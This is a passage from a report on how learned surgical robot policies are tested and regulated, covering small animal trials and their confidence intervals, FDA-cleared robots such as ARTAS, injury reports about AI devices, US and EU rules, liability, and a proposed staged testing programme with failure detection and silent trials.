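Laboratory animals vary less than patients do. The three groups of pigs in Zadey and colleagues' study, 15 animals in all, had median weights between 28.8 and 30 kilograms and median abdominal diameters between 25.5 and 26 centimetres. This uniformity makes it easier to compare two tools, because differences between animals don't obscure the result, but it makes the animals less suitable for testing how well a policy handles variation.

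Training and testing in the same laboratory removes still more variation. Yee and colleagues tested the policy on new rabbits, which guarded against success through memorising particular organs, but they did not test it with a new surgeon's preparation or another hospital's camera. Programs that interpret surgical video often lose accuracy after such a change.

The definition of success can also hide harm. It would have done so for STAR if Saeidi and colleagues had counted only completed joins. The week of observation after the rabbit operations is better evidence of safety than completion alone, but a healthy rabbit's recovery does not predict that of an elderly patient with an infected appendix.

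### What 8 of 8 and 3 of 4 can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Clopper–Pearson method, a cautious choice for small trials, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 8 successes in 8 attempts, the lower limit is the success rate p at which a perfect record would occur only 2.5% of the time:

p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.63

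The true rate could be as low as 63%. The earlier figure of 69% came from placing the whole 5% error allowance at the lower end.

For 3 successes in 4, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.19

The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This gives 1 − p⁴ = 0.025, or p = 0.99. The same method gives these intervals for the completed trials:

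| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| Rabbit appendix removal, whole system | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Rabbit appendix removal, once the policy had started | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| STAR bowel joins completed | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
| STAR bowel joins that held at the highest pressure | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |

Kim and colleagues' robot completed 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 in a row. These steps are not independent attempts, because all 17 steps on one gallbladder share the same anatomy. Treating them as independent would raise the lower limit on the success rate to 97%, but any weakness that shows up only in certain specimens had just eight chances to appear.

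A larger trial would narrow the interval without making the animals more like patients. Suppose a robot succeeded on 990 of 1,000 healthy pigs, which gives an interval of 98.2% to 99.5%. Suppose also that it succeeded in 99% of patients with grade 1 or 2 gallbladders but in only 60% of those with grade 3 or 4. With the British mix of grades, its success rate in patients would be

0.706 × 0.99 + 0.294 × 0.60 = 0.875

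or about 88%. The 60% is invented for the example, but the problem is general. The interval allows for the luck of which pigs the researchers happened to draw from a population of similar pigs. It makes no allowance for a change of population, so the patients' success rate can lie far outside it.

### What animal trials can establish

Animal trials test some things that no dataset can, such as whether a safety stop works in time, as the controller's did in the fourth rabbit. Yee and colleagues also set the system to abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from its port. The shaft crossed that limit on the day of the trial, but only while a person was teleoperating the arms. Live tissue also exposed faults in STAR's set-up that phantoms had not.

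Surgeons also train on pigs. *Laparoscopic skills acqusition in a short term structured training* describes a course in which 62 surgeons who had never performed a keyhole gallbladder removal each practised on ten pig gallbladders inside a model abdomen. Such practice is probably useful for a robot too, as one stage of training. But a surgeon on such a course already knows human anatomy and will normally go on to operate on patients under supervision. A policy trained only on pig gallbladders has no other source of information about what a human duct looks like.

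Some tasks should vary less between species. A needle or a piece of gauze looks the same in a pig and a person, although the tissue around it does not. Camera control seems to be another such task, since the robot mainly has to keep the surgeon's instruments in view. However, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* argues that a robot assisting through a whole operation must understand the stage of the operation and the surgeon's actions, as well as locate instruments and tissue. Camera errors would be easier to correct than a misplaced cut, but the robot could still make more of them in a body unlike those in its training data.

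The claims most likely to carry over are those about the machine itself, such as how accurately the arms follow a command, whether current flows only when the jaws are closed, and how quickly a stop takes effect. Even these need checking in a human-sized body, where a thicker abdominal wall may push harder on the instruments. Evidence that a policy can recover from a missed grasp should partly carry over if human tissue looks and moves like the animals'. Success rates for identifying, clipping and cutting the duct are the least likely to hold, because they depend on anatomy and disease that the animals lacked.

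Failures in animals can be more informative than successes. A policy that picks the wrong tube in a clean, healthy specimen is unlikely to do better in fat and scar tissue. A punctured gallbladder is harder to interpret, since expert surgeons also punctured the gallbladder in 12 of the 15 pigs in Zadey and colleagues' study.

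## Robots already used on patients, and the rules for clearing them

The robots that hospitals already use avoid much of this problem, because most of them follow a plan or a surgeon's hands instead of imitating demonstrations. Lee and colleagues placed seven of the 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) above level 1, the level at which the surgeon controls every movement:

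| Robot | Level | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| TSolution One | 3 | mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | positions the needle guide for a prostate biopsy |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | finds hair follicles and cuts them out |
| AquaBeam | 2 | removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| TMINI | 2 | corrects the surgeon's hand movements to fit a plan for knee surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | makes set movements that help steer instruments in heart procedures |
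| Senhance | 2 | moves the endoscope camera |

Some machines outside this list also follow a fixed plan. According to Gumbs and colleagues, in laser eye surgery the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then make a programmed sequence of cuts.

The FDA submissions for two of the 49 robots, Senhance and Cirq, mentioned machine learning. It helped move the camera, measure in three dimensions and match a scan to the patient's body. Three other robots, including ARTAS, were marketed as using machine learning, but their FDA summaries did not mention it. Someone who reads only the FDA summary may therefore not find out that a robot has training data, let alone which patients supplied it. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why the marketing and the summaries differed.

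Surgical robots began with camera control. The first one that the FDA cleared, AESOP in 1993, positioned an endoscope.

Lee and colleagues' descriptions don't suggest that any of the seven robots learned its movements from recorded operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots can do, but the three at that level mill bone, take biopsies and harvest hair. The review also notes a lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Lee and colleagues' count ends in December 2023, so it omits later clearances.

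Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying data from tests on patients. These were all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots were therefore more likely to have patient data, but these counts do not show how varied the patients were.

### A robot cleared for men with straight, dark hair

The FDA did limit one robot, ARTAS, to patients with a particular trait. ARTAS takes hair follicles from one part of the scalp so that a doctor can transplant them to a bald area. Its cameras locate each follicle and estimate the hair's angle, thickness and length, and then a needle and a spinning punch cut the follicle free. The software repeats its calculations 60 times a second to allow for the patient's movements, according to the manufacturer Restoration Robotics in its annual report for 2018 (*Form 10-K*).

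The FDA cleared ARTAS in April 2011 for men with male pattern baldness "who have black or brown straight hair". The quotation is from the manufacturer's application summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *K103428 · Restoration Robotics, Inc.* The clearance did not cover women, or men with blond, red, grey, white or curly hair.

The summary gives no reason for the restriction, but it matches the patients in the trial that supported the clearance. Restoration Robotics enrolled 36 men at two American clinics, all with straight brown or black hair. After nine months, the follicles harvested by the robot had survived about as well as those harvested by hand. Most of the men had black hair, and the summary has no separate result for those with brown hair, so the evidence for brown-haired men was thin even though the clearance covers them. No one reported an adverse event, but with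 only 36 patients the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier for the animal trials.

There may also have been a technical reason. Bernstein Medical, a clinic that offers the procedure, explains in *Robotic FUE with Gray or Curly Hair?* (2016) that the robot cannot detect white or very light blond hair unless the patient dyes it. Curl above the skin matters less, because staff shave the hair to about a millimetre. But in some patients of African descent the hair also curves below the skin, where the punch has to cut around it, so the clinic suggests a slightly larger punch.

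Later clearances expanded the robot's functions without widening the population it was cleared for. A clearance in 2013, summarised in Innolitics' *K123548 · Restoration Robotics, Inc.*, let ARTAS make the small incisions that receive the transplanted hair. A second, in March 2018, let it implant the hair as well, and FDA (2018) repeats the original restriction word for word. In its report for that year, the manufacturer said only that it "may pursue" a wider clearance. As of November 2025, Innolitics' *ARTAS System*, a list of clearances for this type of device, showed none after 2018, so the FDA had apparently not widened the cleared population by then.

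The 2018 clearance also shows that a robot can pass a comparison without matching the human result. Each of 30 patients received 140 hairs from the robot in one patch of scalp and 140 by hand in another. After nine months, the hair count had risen by an average of 83.2 in the robot's patches and 91.4 in the hand-implanted patches. To pass, the robot could fall short by no more than 14 hairs. The average shortfall was 8.2, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval works out at about 13.5, so the robot passed narrowly.

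The restricted clearance did not stop clinics from offering the robot to other patients. American doctors may use a cleared device outside its stated purpose, and Bernstein Medical, which sells the procedure and so has an interest in promoting it, told patients in 2016 that ARTAS could treat hair of any colour. The review *Robotic Horizons in Plastic Surgery* lists reduced accuracy with certain hair types among the robot's limitations.

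ARTAS is good evidence that a robot can suit some patients better than others, but weak evidence of training-data bias. Its maker refers to artificial intelligence algorithms, while Innolitics, in its summary of the 2013 clearance, describes the software as rule-based. A hand-written rule for detecting dark lines on pale skin would miss white hair even if no training data were involved.

### Injury reports and what they leave out

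Once a device is in use, reports of injuries and malfunctions might reveal a weakness that its trials missed. A Reuters investigation from February 2026 examined such reports for devices that use AI (republished by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system that shows where a surgeon's instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. TruDi is not a robot, but a surgeon who relies on a wrong position can make the same mistake a robot would.

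TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its supplier, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Until then the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of one patient's skull. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

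The yearly rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four. That is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish that the AI was at fault. The number of operations is missing, so the increase could partly reflect wider use. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Most of the injury reports concern the location of the instruments, whereas Acclarent describes the machine learning as identifying parts of the anatomy and finding the shortest path between two points. These functions may interact, but it isn't clear from the reports whether they did.

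The wider figures have the same problem, because a report about a device that uses AI may concern an unrelated fault, such as a broken cable. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, but only 115 of them (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming.

Finding the cause of a reported failure usually depends on the manufacturer, which holds the device's records. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that only one report was correct. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

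Training-data bias is even harder to detect from these reports. The FDA's form has boxes for a patient's age, sex and weight, but people often leave them blank, and there is no standard box for an artery that branches or a duct buried in scar tissue. Even complete forms would not be enough, because they would not show how many patients of each kind the robot had operated on. Suppose a clipping robot injured six patients with unusual anatomy and six with ordinary anatomy. If it had operated on 100 of the first kind and 1,900 of the second, the risk would be 19 times as high for those with unusual anatomy, but the reports would show only six injuries in each group.

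### What US rules require

Of the 49 robots, 44 reached the American market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. For ARTAS, the predicates were another hair transplant device and ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone. The other five robots used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. None of the 49 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route, which is for high-risk devices and requires extensive evidence, including trials on people.

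A 510(k) submission needs data from patients only if the FDA asks for them, and the law behind it does not specifically require representative training data or results by subgroup. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, and report performance for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final. A company can depart from it if it satisfies the law another way, but a reviewer can still ask for the missing information before clearing the device.

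Separate guidance covers changes after clearance. The manufacturer normally makes the initial decision on whether a change is big enough to need a new submission, and Restoration Robotics says companies record many minor changes in an internal letter. Retraining a policy fits this system badly because the robot may move differently afterwards even though it looks the same. Since 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong, and can then make them without a new submission. The guidance on writing a plan is advisory, but once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer must follow it or submit the change for review.

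For a surgical policy, such a plan could let a company add demonstrations of inflamed gallbladders as it obtains them, but it could do harm if the tests covered only the new cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, final training on a phantom seems to have erased much of what GR00T-H had learned about real tissue. A sound plan would repeat the old tests after every round of training.

### What EU rules require

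The EU's medical device regulation is binding and requires a clinical evaluation of every device, normally based on data from patients. A company can sometimes use data from an equivalent device instead of running a new trial, but implants and devices in the highest risk class generally need one. A company that runs a trial must describe how well its participants represent the patients the device is for. The regulation has no specific rule about the data used to train an algorithm.

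The EU's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could affect health and identify gaps in the data. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as a robot that cuts tissue would.

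These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Under a separate proposal that the European Commission made in December 2025, most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, so the 2028 date is uncertain for surgical robots.

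| Rule | Representative data | Results by subgroup | Tests on patients | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) route | no specific rule | no specific rule | if the FDA asks | yes |
| FDA guidance on AI software | recommended | recommended | depends on the device | no |
| FDA guidance on change plans | recommended | recommended | depends on the change | no, but an authorised plan is |
| EU medical device regulation | for trial participants, a description | no general rule | patient data normally, a new trial sometimes | yes |
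| EU AI Act | required | where appropriate | no separate rule | from August 2028 for devices |

The phrase "sufficiently representative" still leaves a lot to judgement. A dataset could match a country's patients by age and sex yet contain no one with a second cystic artery. Whoever assesses the robot would have to know which traits matter for the operation it performs.

### Who answers for a known gap

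ImitateCholec reports discarding specimens with abnormal anatomy. Suppose a company trains a clipping robot on this dataset, and the robot cuts the wrong vessel in a patient whose artery branches. In the United States, the patient could sue the company for a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the surgeon or hospital for negligence. The company could hardly claim that it had not known about this gap in the data. But the patient would still have to show that the gap caused the injury, perhaps by having experts run the same policy on specimens with and without the branch.

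A clear warning moves some of the responsibility to the surgeon. If the instructions exclude abnormal anatomy and the surgeon starts the robot anyway, the company has a better defence, though that defence is weaker if its salespeople encouraged the excluded use.

The route to market also affects whether injured patients can sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring design claims under state law over a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims over devices with full premarket approval. Stricter review could therefore make robots safer but leave injured patients with less chance of compensation.

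Even who manufactured a system can be disputed. Acclarent has told the courts in the TruDi cases that it only distributed the system and did not design or make it. In the EU, a new product liability directive will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the manufacturer broke mandatory safety rules or withheld evidence. Once the AI Act's data rules apply, a court could use that presumption against a company that ignored them.

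### Gradual clearance or stricter evidence

Developers favour clearing robots in small steps. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) lists better precision, fewer errors and better outcomes as the hoped-for benefits of autonomous surgery, and slow approval would delay them. Lee and colleagues warn that full premarket approval takes much more time and money than the usual route. Large companies can manage that more easily than new ones, and specialties with few patients could fall further behind. Small steps could also help developers collect training data, because pigs can't supply examples of human disease and a robot doing simple tasks on patients under supervision may be one of the few practical ways to record them.

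Critics reply that because each new device needs to resemble only the one before it, a series of small changes can produce a device very different from the first. Lee and colleagues call this predicate creep. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices get clearance by citing older products that had no AI. He does not think the FDA's traditional approach can ensure that such devices are safe and effective. Reuters also cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

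The FDA may also be less able to examine training data than it was. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main review units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesman said that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

The history of ARTAS partly supports both sides. The FDA cleared the robot's new functions one at a time, and the first and last were each tested in a comparative trial on patients. But over seven years of clearances, the company never obtained one for women or for people with other hair types, and during that time at least one clinic used the robot on hair types it wasn't cleared for.

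The developers' case is stronger for robots that follow a plan, because the surgeon can inspect the plan before the robot moves. Lee and colleagues accept that relying on the surgeon's final decision may be adequate for the robots cleared so far, but doubt that it will be for more autonomous ones. With a learned policy, the surgeon has less to approve and sometimes very little time to do it. In Yee and colleagues' trial, the robot finished operating on one rabbit in 15 seconds.

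Regulators could compromise by clearing a learned policy only for the kinds of patient it has been tested on, as the FDA did with ARTAS, and by requiring follow-up of everyone it treats. The FDA can already require follow-up in a larger population as a condition of premarket approval. Restricting the patients would be harder in abdominal surgery than in hair transplants, because a doctor can see the colour of a man's hair before switching on the robot but may not discover that an artery branches until the dissection is under way.

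## Tests needed before a learned policy operates on patients

A restriction to certain patients is easier to enforce when the robot takes over late in the operation. Suppose a surgeon exposes the cystic duct and artery, places the clips, and hands control to a learned policy just for cutting the duct. By then the surgeon has seen most of the relevant anatomy and can keep control if, for example, the artery branches. The policy has to find the duct, bring the open scissors between the clips, cut, and withdraw. It could cut the wrong tube, cut on the wrong side of a clip, or injure other tissue on the way in.

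### The IDEAL framework and DECIDE-AI

IDEAL is a staged plan for evaluating new operations and surgical devices. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describes stage 1 as the first use in a few people, stage 2a as refinement in a small selected group, and stage 2b as larger studies by several teams. Stage 3 compares the device with standard treatment, and stage 4 is long-term monitoring. In *IDEAL-D Framework for Device Innovation*, Marcus, Bennett and colleagues added a stage 0 for work done before the device is used on patients.

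DECIDE-AI is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when an AI system first influences the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues drew it up with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022).

Neither framework fits a learned policy well. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that IDEAL exists partly because the results of an operation depend on the surgeon's skill and learning curve. A policy has no such curve, and retraining it can change every copy at once. Unlike a surgeon's bad habit, a flaw in a policy affects patients at every hospital that installs it.

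DECIDE-AI is for systems that support human decisions, so it assumes that a person can accept or reject the system's advice. Vasey and colleagues also stress that it covers how researchers report a study and does not ensure that the study is good. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend both DECIDE-AI and IDEAL for AI-guided robots, but acknowledge that IDEAL leaves out some problems specific to AI.

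A programme for the duct-cutting policy could have seven stages. The stopping rules below are suggestions and go further than either framework:

| Stage | Bias it can expose | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended patients | groups left out by oversight | surgeons cannot reliably recognise an excluded case |
| Audit the data | missing anatomy, disease, hospitals or surgeons | an intended group has no demonstrations |
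| Test on held-out recordings | dependence on one hospital, surgeon or robot | one group does clearly worse than the others |
| Operate on difficult tissue | misleading cues and compounding errors | the policy cuts anything except the duct |
| Run silently during human operations | differences between test tissue and patients | the policy proposes a wrong cut and raises no alarm |
| Operate under supervision | unfamiliar cases that earlier tests missed | an injury, or a wrong approach that the surgeon stops late |
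| Monitor every patient | rare anatomy and changes over time | a serious injury, or a rise in near misses |

Stopping need not end the project. The team would have to find the cause, correct it and repeat the earlier tests.

### How many operations without harm are enough

Suppose the policy harms a patient with probability p in each operation, independently of the others. The chance of n operations without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

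(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The lowest bile duct injury rate given earlier for surgeons was 0.3%. A developer who wants to show that the policy's rate is no higher would need 3/0.003, or about 1,000, operations without an injury.

A trial of 1,000 operations without an injury could still miss a high injury rate in a subgroup. If 5% of patients have a certain anatomy, the trial would include about 50 of them, and zero injuries among 50 patients rules out only injury rates above about 6%. The trial would need 1,000 patients with that anatomy, or about 20,000 unselected patients, to rule out rates above 0.3% in the subgroup.

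Deliberately recruiting patients with a given anatomical variation greatly reduces the number a test must enrol. This is more practical for the duct-cutting task than for a whole operation, because the surgeon sees the anatomy before handing over control and hospitals could enrol patients at that point. However, if a variation occurs in 5% of patients, surgeons would still have to examine about 20,000 to find 1,000.

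A good policy could also fail this test by chance. If its true injury rate were 0.1%, it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. After one injury, the trial would need about 1,580 operations in total to rule out a rate of 0.3%, and after two it would need about 2,100.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the way developers rate risk in stage 0. Marcus and colleagues ask them to list every way a device could fail, score each for likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. Cutting the main bile duct would score at least 4 for severity, which covers permanent impairment or life-threatening injury. A likelihood score of 2 means less than one failure in 1,000 uses, and a score of 1 means less than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, developers would need 3,000 and 30,000 uses without a failure to support those scores, but they assign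 them before any patient has had the operation. Engineers can estimate how often a motor fails from long tests of the part, but a policy's failure rate depends on which patients it operates on, so a low likelihood score at this stage would rest mostly on judgement.

Marcus and colleagues also classify control software with the hardware it controls, so a policy that closes a pair of scissors is in the same class as the scissors, whatever its training data. Because the class doesn't account for training data, the list of possible failures has to include data failures, such as "the policy has no example of a short duct".

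### Defining the patients and auditing the data

The developer should write down which patients the policy is intended for before testing it, because exclusions chosen afterwards can hide a bad result. For a first version, the intended patients might be adults having a planned operation, with a fully exposed duct at least 20 millimetres long, a single artery and no active bleeding.

Excluding a group of patients protects them from a policy that wasn't trained on anatomy like theirs, but it also denies them any benefit the robot brings. A robot limited to grades 1 and 2 on the British difficulty scale would be unavailable to more than a quarter of patients, and men and older people would probably be overrepresented among them.

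An exclusion works only if the surgeon can recognise the excluded cases. Surgeons may overlook a second cystic artery, so the robot would operate on some patients who have one even if its instructions excluded them. The developer should include patients with traits that surgeons often miss in the intended population, and test the policy on them.

The audit then compares this description with the demonstrations, counting patients or specimens instead of recordings. ImitateCholec's 18,343 demonstrations would count as 34 gallbladders. If a group on the intended list has no demonstrations, the developer can either record some or take the group off the list. A small number is harder to judge because there is no theoretical minimum, so later tests have to determine whether it was enough.

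### Held-out hospitals, surgeons, robots and anatomies

The next tests use recordings that were not used in training. The developer leaves out one hospital's recordings, trains the policy on the rest, tests it on the ones left out, and repeats this for each hospital. The same procedure works for surgeons and for types of anatomy. Leaving out a type of anatomy is especially useful because it gives some idea of how the policy would handle a variation nobody has thought of.

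Prediction error is a poor guide to safety, so the score should depend on things that matter to the patient, such as which tube the policy heads for, how far its proposed cut lies from the clips, and whether it closes the scissors too early. Results should be reported separately for every held-out group. An outside body should keep a final set of recordings that the developer can use only once, because a developer who tests ten versions on the same set and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

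Robots are harder to hold out for testing. GR00T-H, the surgical model trained on Open-H, has a separate output layer for each robot configuration because cables stretch and wear differently on each machine. The description in *Open-H-Embodiment* implies that a new configuration would have no trained layer, so the team would need some demonstrations from it before running any test. A fairer test of such a policy would be to run it on a second machine of the same configuration, and on the first machine after its instruments have worn.

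### Trials on deliberately difficult tissue

In the next test, the policy has to control the instruments, so that its own errors affect what it sees. The team should collect abnormal specimens for this test that a training set might leave out.

The specimens should include switched tubes, branching arteries, short ducts, and tubes partly buried in fat. The team could add moving tissue, fluid running through the vessels, smoke, and worn instruments. It should change one condition at a time before combining them, so it can identify the cause of a failure. Surgeons should operate on matching specimens with the same robot. If they also struggle, the specimen may be too difficult to be a useful test of the policy.

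Each trial can end in a correct cut, a request for help or an unsafe action. A simple success rate would count the last two as failures, although the policy should ask for help in a confusing case. But a policy that asks for help in most ordinary cases would be useless, so the team also needs a limit on unnecessary requests.

If a policy takes no unsafe action in 60 specimens with one type of anatomy, a team can use the rule of three to rule out an unsafe rate above about 5% for that type. If about 10% of pig specimens are abnormal, as in ImitateCholec, the team would have to examine about 600 to find 60 abnormal ones of any kind. Phantoms could supply rarer types, but their tissue is less realistic. Tests in live animals would then add bleeding and breathing, and the Open-H team describes animal tests as a necessary step before its system is used in people.

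### Learned simulators as test beds

A simulator could provide test cases with rare anatomy much more cheaply. Developers could use the Open-H team's video generator, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, to test policies as well as to create training data. The policy outputs movements based on a generated image, the simulator generates the images that would result from those movements, and the cycle repeats.

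The simulator's video is less accurate for tissue than for bench exercises, and repeated runs of the same tissue episode also varied more. The tissue result comes from at most 14 episodes of about seven seconds each. It combines patients, cadavers and ex vivo tissue, so there is no separate figure for patients. A simulator like this may therefore be least reliable for tissue, where developers most need it.

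The team's test also replayed recorded movements, which are easier to simulate than movements chosen by a policy. A failing policy would push the simulator towards events that are rare in its training data, such as scissors closing on the wrong tube. If the simulator then generates a harmless image, the policy appears safe.

Some evidence suggests that learned simulators are useful for comparing policies. An earlier version of the simulator, trained on suturing with the dVRK, generated videos of whole attempts, and a second program judged whether each had succeeded. *Open-H-Embodiment* cites a strong correlation between these scores and success on the real robot, and its team used the method to choose between versions of GR00T-H. But correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a simulator overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, its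 scores would correlate perfectly with real success rates but underestimate the risk.

The policy and the simulator may also have learned from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no duct on the right of the artery, the simulator may fail to generate one properly, and the test would miss the gap it was meant to find. A developer can reasonably use a simulator to reject weak versions of the policy before a laboratory test. But approval should depend on tests on real tissue, at least until someone has compared simulated and real failure rates for each type of anatomy.

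### Silent trials during human operations

In a silent trial, a surgeon operates as usual while the policy receives the same live images and proposes movements that the robot does not carry out. Vasey and colleagues call this "shadow mode" and distinguish it from live evaluation, in which the system's output affects the patient.

A silent trial is the first chance to test the policy on the anatomy and disease of many patients without letting it touch them. If the pooled rates given earlier hold, 1,000 unselected operations would include about 72 patients with two arteries, 54 with a short duct and 10 with a stray duct from the liver. The hospital could also record each patient's age, sex, body size and disease to provide the subgroup counts missing from existing studies.

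The fairest time to compare the policy with the surgeon is after the scissors have come into view but before they point at either tube. The policy should have to identify its target then, because once the surgeon has moved the scissors towards the duct, the policy can match the surgeon's choice simply by continuing in the same direction. The team should fix the scoring rule in advance.

A policy can disagree with the surgeon and still be right, because there may be several safe places to cut. Surgeons also make mistakes, and a policy that agreed with one who misidentified the duct would score well for a dangerous proposal. A panel that does not know which proposal came from the policy could judge the cases where the policy and the surgeon disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed.

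A silent trial of a policy that relies on bulky wrist cameras, like Kim and colleagues', would require a version of the policy that works without them. Like any video study, a silent trial also cannot measure compounding error.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

The policy also needs a way to detect when it should stop. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats this as the job of a second program, which assesses the scene and either lets the policy act or requests that a person take over. This second program can miss a coming failure or interrupt when the policy would have succeeded. Unnecessary interruptions can also cause harm by drawing the supervisor away from another patient or robot.

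If the surgeon can be relied on to finish safely, the robot should hand back control when qC is greater than c, where q is the probability that the policy will fail, C is the harm from that failure and c is the harm from an interruption. Equivalently, it should hand back control when q is greater than c/C. If a wrong cut is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, this threshold is 0.01%. A few dozen attempts are too few to test whether a detector can estimate a probability that small.

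*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tested a detector on an ACT policy that picked up a needle in simulation. Using images from a wrist camera, the detector caught all 20 dropped needles and 18 of 20 insecure grasps, with no false alarms in 20 normal attempts. With a fixed camera, it caught 12 dropped needles and none of the insecure grasps. An endoscope's view may be closer to the fixed camera's. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 20 attempts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Unusual anatomy may also be harder to detect than a dropped needle, because the patient may look normal until the policy picks the wrong tube.

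Another approach measures how stable the policy's predictions are. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that turns random noise into a sequence of movements. The program generates two sequences from almost the same noise and measures the distance between them at each step. If the distance passes a limit or rises suddenly, the robot carries out only the steps before that point, then takes a new image and predicts again.

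On soft phantoms, this raised success at lifting and cutting out a piece of tissue from 11 to 16 in 20 attempts, and success at handling a needle from 11 to 12. Part of the gain probably came from the robot carrying out fewer movements at a time. In a separate comparison with 10 attempts per setting, the policy cut out the tissue 4 times with the longest fixed sequence, 6 times with the best fixed length and 7 times with the new method. Su and colleagues did not measure how many failures their program detected, and the program makes the robot predict again instead of calling a surgeon.

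Agreement between two predictions is also weak evidence that either is right. A policy that has learned to cut the tube on the left will produce nearly identical movements every time, including in a patient whose duct is on the right. A detector for the duct-cutting task therefore needs a check that does not depend on the policy, such as a separate program that identifies the duct or a mark the surgeon places on it before the robot takes over.

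Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 5% of patients have unfamiliar anatomy, and a detector catches 90% of them but raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary cases. In 1,000 operations, it would catch 45 of the 50 unfamiliar cases and raise about 48 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The policy would operate on the other five patients with unfamiliar anatomy without a warning.

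### The problem of late takeover

An alarm helps only if the surgeon has time to act on it. If the scissors move at 10 millimetres a second and the surgeon needs one second to notice the alarm and stop them, they will travel 10 millimetres, which is more than the width of the duct. A surgeon who has been watching instead of operating must also work out what has gone wrong before correcting it.

The tests should measure both the share of failures detected and how long surgeons have after the alarm to stop the robot before it causes harm. A team can do this on phantoms by making the robot approach the wrong tube at moments the supervising surgeons can't predict. If the surgeons often stop the robot only after it has touched the wrong tube, the design needs to change, however accurate the detector is.

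The robot could stop with the open scissors around the tube and wait for the surgeon to approve the cut, much as STAR's operator approved the firing of the needle. The surgeon would then have as long as necessary to decide before the irreversible step. This would also bring the system closer to the decision support that DECIDE-AI covers, because the surgeon could accept or reject the proposed cut.

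The approval step introduces a different risk, because after hundreds of correct proposals a surgeon may approve the next one without looking closely. Vasey and colleagues discussed how users' trust changes with experience but left it off the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it. For this task, a team could measure it indirectly by including wrong proposals in regular simulator sessions and counting how many the surgeons approve.

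### The first patients

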